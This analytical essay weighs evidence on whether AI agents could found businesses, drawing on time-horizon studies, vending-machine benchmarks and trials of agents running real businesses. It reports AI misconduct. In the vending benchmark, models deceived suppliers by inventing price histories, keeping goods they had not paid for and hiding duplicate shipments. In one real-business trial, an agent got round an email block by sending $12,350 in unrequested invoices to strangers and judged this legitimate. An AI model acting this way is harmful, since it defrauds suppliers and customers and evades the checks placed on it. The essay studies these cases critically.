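Much of a founder's 14,000 hours goes on emails, budgets and job interviews that a model might handle one at a time, so the longest connected piece of work could be far shorter. But the 14,000 hours leave out the years of waiting to learn whether customers stay.

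*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. One more doubling may therefore mean more progress at some lengths than at others, which is another reason to distrust an extrapolation over nine doublings.

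METR's earlier set also had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 were 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026), and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The harder tasks introduced in November were meant for that range.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison mixes tasks and methods, so the exact multiples mean little. Still, a difference that large suggests that models lose much of their apparent time horizon when the work is less tidy, and running a start-up is less tidy than most research at an AI company.

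### Is there a growing chasm?

METR's November evaluation also included work that is hard to score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

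In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which leading agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

This is good evidence that a gap exists, but weaker evidence that it is growing. One round of rejected papers doesn't show whether earlier agents would have done worse. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the gap could still be growing if models are improving faster on verifiable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiments regularly with newer models, which would show the trend more clearly.

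The disagreement matters for a founder model because most of its training would have to come from tasks with checkable results. A developer could keep training on mathematics and code and wait if open-ended skill follows a year or two behind, but would need a way to train judgement directly if the gap keeps widening.

### A simulated vending machine and real shops

Running a small business is a more direct test of transfer. Andon Labs builds such tests and has run them both in simulation and with real customers. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results as of September.

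| Model | Average final balance | Compared with the starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times as much |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times as much |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times as much |

These large profits show that models can stay organised through a long series of orders, prices and deliveries, which counts in favour of transfer. But the three newest models all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The score counts only money, so deception doesn't lower it unless the simulated suppliers respond. Real suppliers could stop delivering or go to court.

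Models have done worse at running real shops. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. It mostly stopped losing money in a second phase, after Anthropic introduced newer models, better tools and a procedure for checking costs before quoting a price. Because Anthropic made all these changes, we can't credit the improvement to the models alone.

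A similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* had more difficult customers. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The simulated year doesn't include customers who try to bankrupt the machine for a story, as these journalists did.

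Andon Labs has also opened full-sized premises, with mixed results. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account of a shop that had no customers and was losing money quickly. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports much more favourably on a Stockholm café two weeks after an agent named Mona took over its lease, budget and operations. Two weeks of brisk trade doesn't show that the café is profitable, and some people may visit only once, because an AI runs it.

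### Starting a business in three days

Bottleneck Labs, a company that runs and publishes experiments with AI agents, gave agents more freedom than a shop allows, since a shop comes with premises and a line of business. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the company's first trial, in which one agent had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app, with the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

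The agent worked competently on the code but could not get past the bot detectors on the sites where it tried to advertise. It then paid $99.50 for a campaign in which 50 testers would install the app and have an incentive to buy it. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and the app earned no new revenue.

The agent lost $447 according to the headline, but its bank and card balances fell by only $99.50, from $350.00 to $250.50, which is exactly the price of the tester campaign. The other $347.50 is probably the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck Labs counted that cost in the losses of its next trial.

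The second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each, a computer, an email address, a bank account and up to 72 hours. The instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together the models attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their balances fell by about $360 in total, and running them cost around another $2,800. Most of the models spent most of their time asleep, one for over 40 hours in a row.

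Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audited public software projects. It emailed project owners free reports until its email providers blocked it. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, so it got around the block by sending 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to people who had never ordered anything. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale, for $81, after sending unwanted emails to job seekers. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

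Each model had only one attempt, and no human founder tried the same task for comparison. If every model had the same chance of earning something, seven failures would still be consistent with a chance as high as 35%. The instructions were also to make money immediately, with no mention of lawful conduct or the company's reputation. Different instructions might have led to less spam, although employees don't usually need an instruction not to bill strangers.

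Andon Labs published the results of a larger trial, with newer models and stricter rules, on December 5, 2026. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages, required easy refunds, and excluded products that a customer could get by asking a chatbot. The table uses the figures for each business from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

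| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, but few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either. Five of the businesses found at least one paying customer, which is more informative. None of the seven agents in the earlier trial had found one.

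Training on three-day profits from such a trial would teach a policy not to invest. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least, and a model that did nothing would have beaten it. GRPO compares each result with the average, which here was a loss of $183. It would therefore give the highest advantage to Exhibit Volume, a business that lost $18 and sold nothing, and the lowest to Same Day Funeral Programs, which lost $503 but made two sales.

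### Short skills or long judgement

These results may mean that founding a company consists mostly of short tasks. A founder writes, negotiates, budgets, hires and notices when a plan isn't working, and each of these gives some feedback within days. A model that learns to do them well enough, and to keep track of what it has already done, may then be able to found a company. The horizon generalization that Kim and colleagues observed supports this, as do the gains on harder mathematics in *h1*, the gains on other engineering tasks in *KLong*, and the simulated vending machine, where models made a profit over a year of small decisions.

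The other reading is that the important decisions, such as which market to enter or when to abandon a product, call for judgement that only feedback from long tasks can teach. The rejected research papers and the useless AI-designed tests fit this reading, because the models had the technical skills but chose poorly what to do with them. *h1* also offers some support. Practice on single questions did not teach the model to handle chains of them, so length can require a skill of its own. But the model learned that skill from chains only slightly longer than the ones it had mastered, and a developer might be able to train a model the same way on businesses that run for a week, then a month, then a quarter.

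The real businesses are weaker evidence for the second reading than they seem. The models' most obvious mistakes, such as sending invoices to strangers, brought complaints or losses within hours, so training with quick feedback could have taught the models to avoid them. Other failures came from bot detectors and blocked email accounts rather than poor judgement. None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether a model would make decisions that look sensible for two years and then ruin the company.

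A longer experiment in Kenya tested AI's advice instead of its ability to run a business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned 640 small-business owners either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. Over five months, the adviser made no detectable difference to average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well did roughly 15% to 20% better with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did around 8% to 10% worse.

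One possible explanation is that the more successful owners were better at recognising which advice suited their business. In that case, the model was useful for short tasks but depended on the owners' judgement. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might give struggling owners better advice. But a model running a business alone would have to choose among its own suggestions, and the trial gives no evidence that it would choose as the successful owners did.
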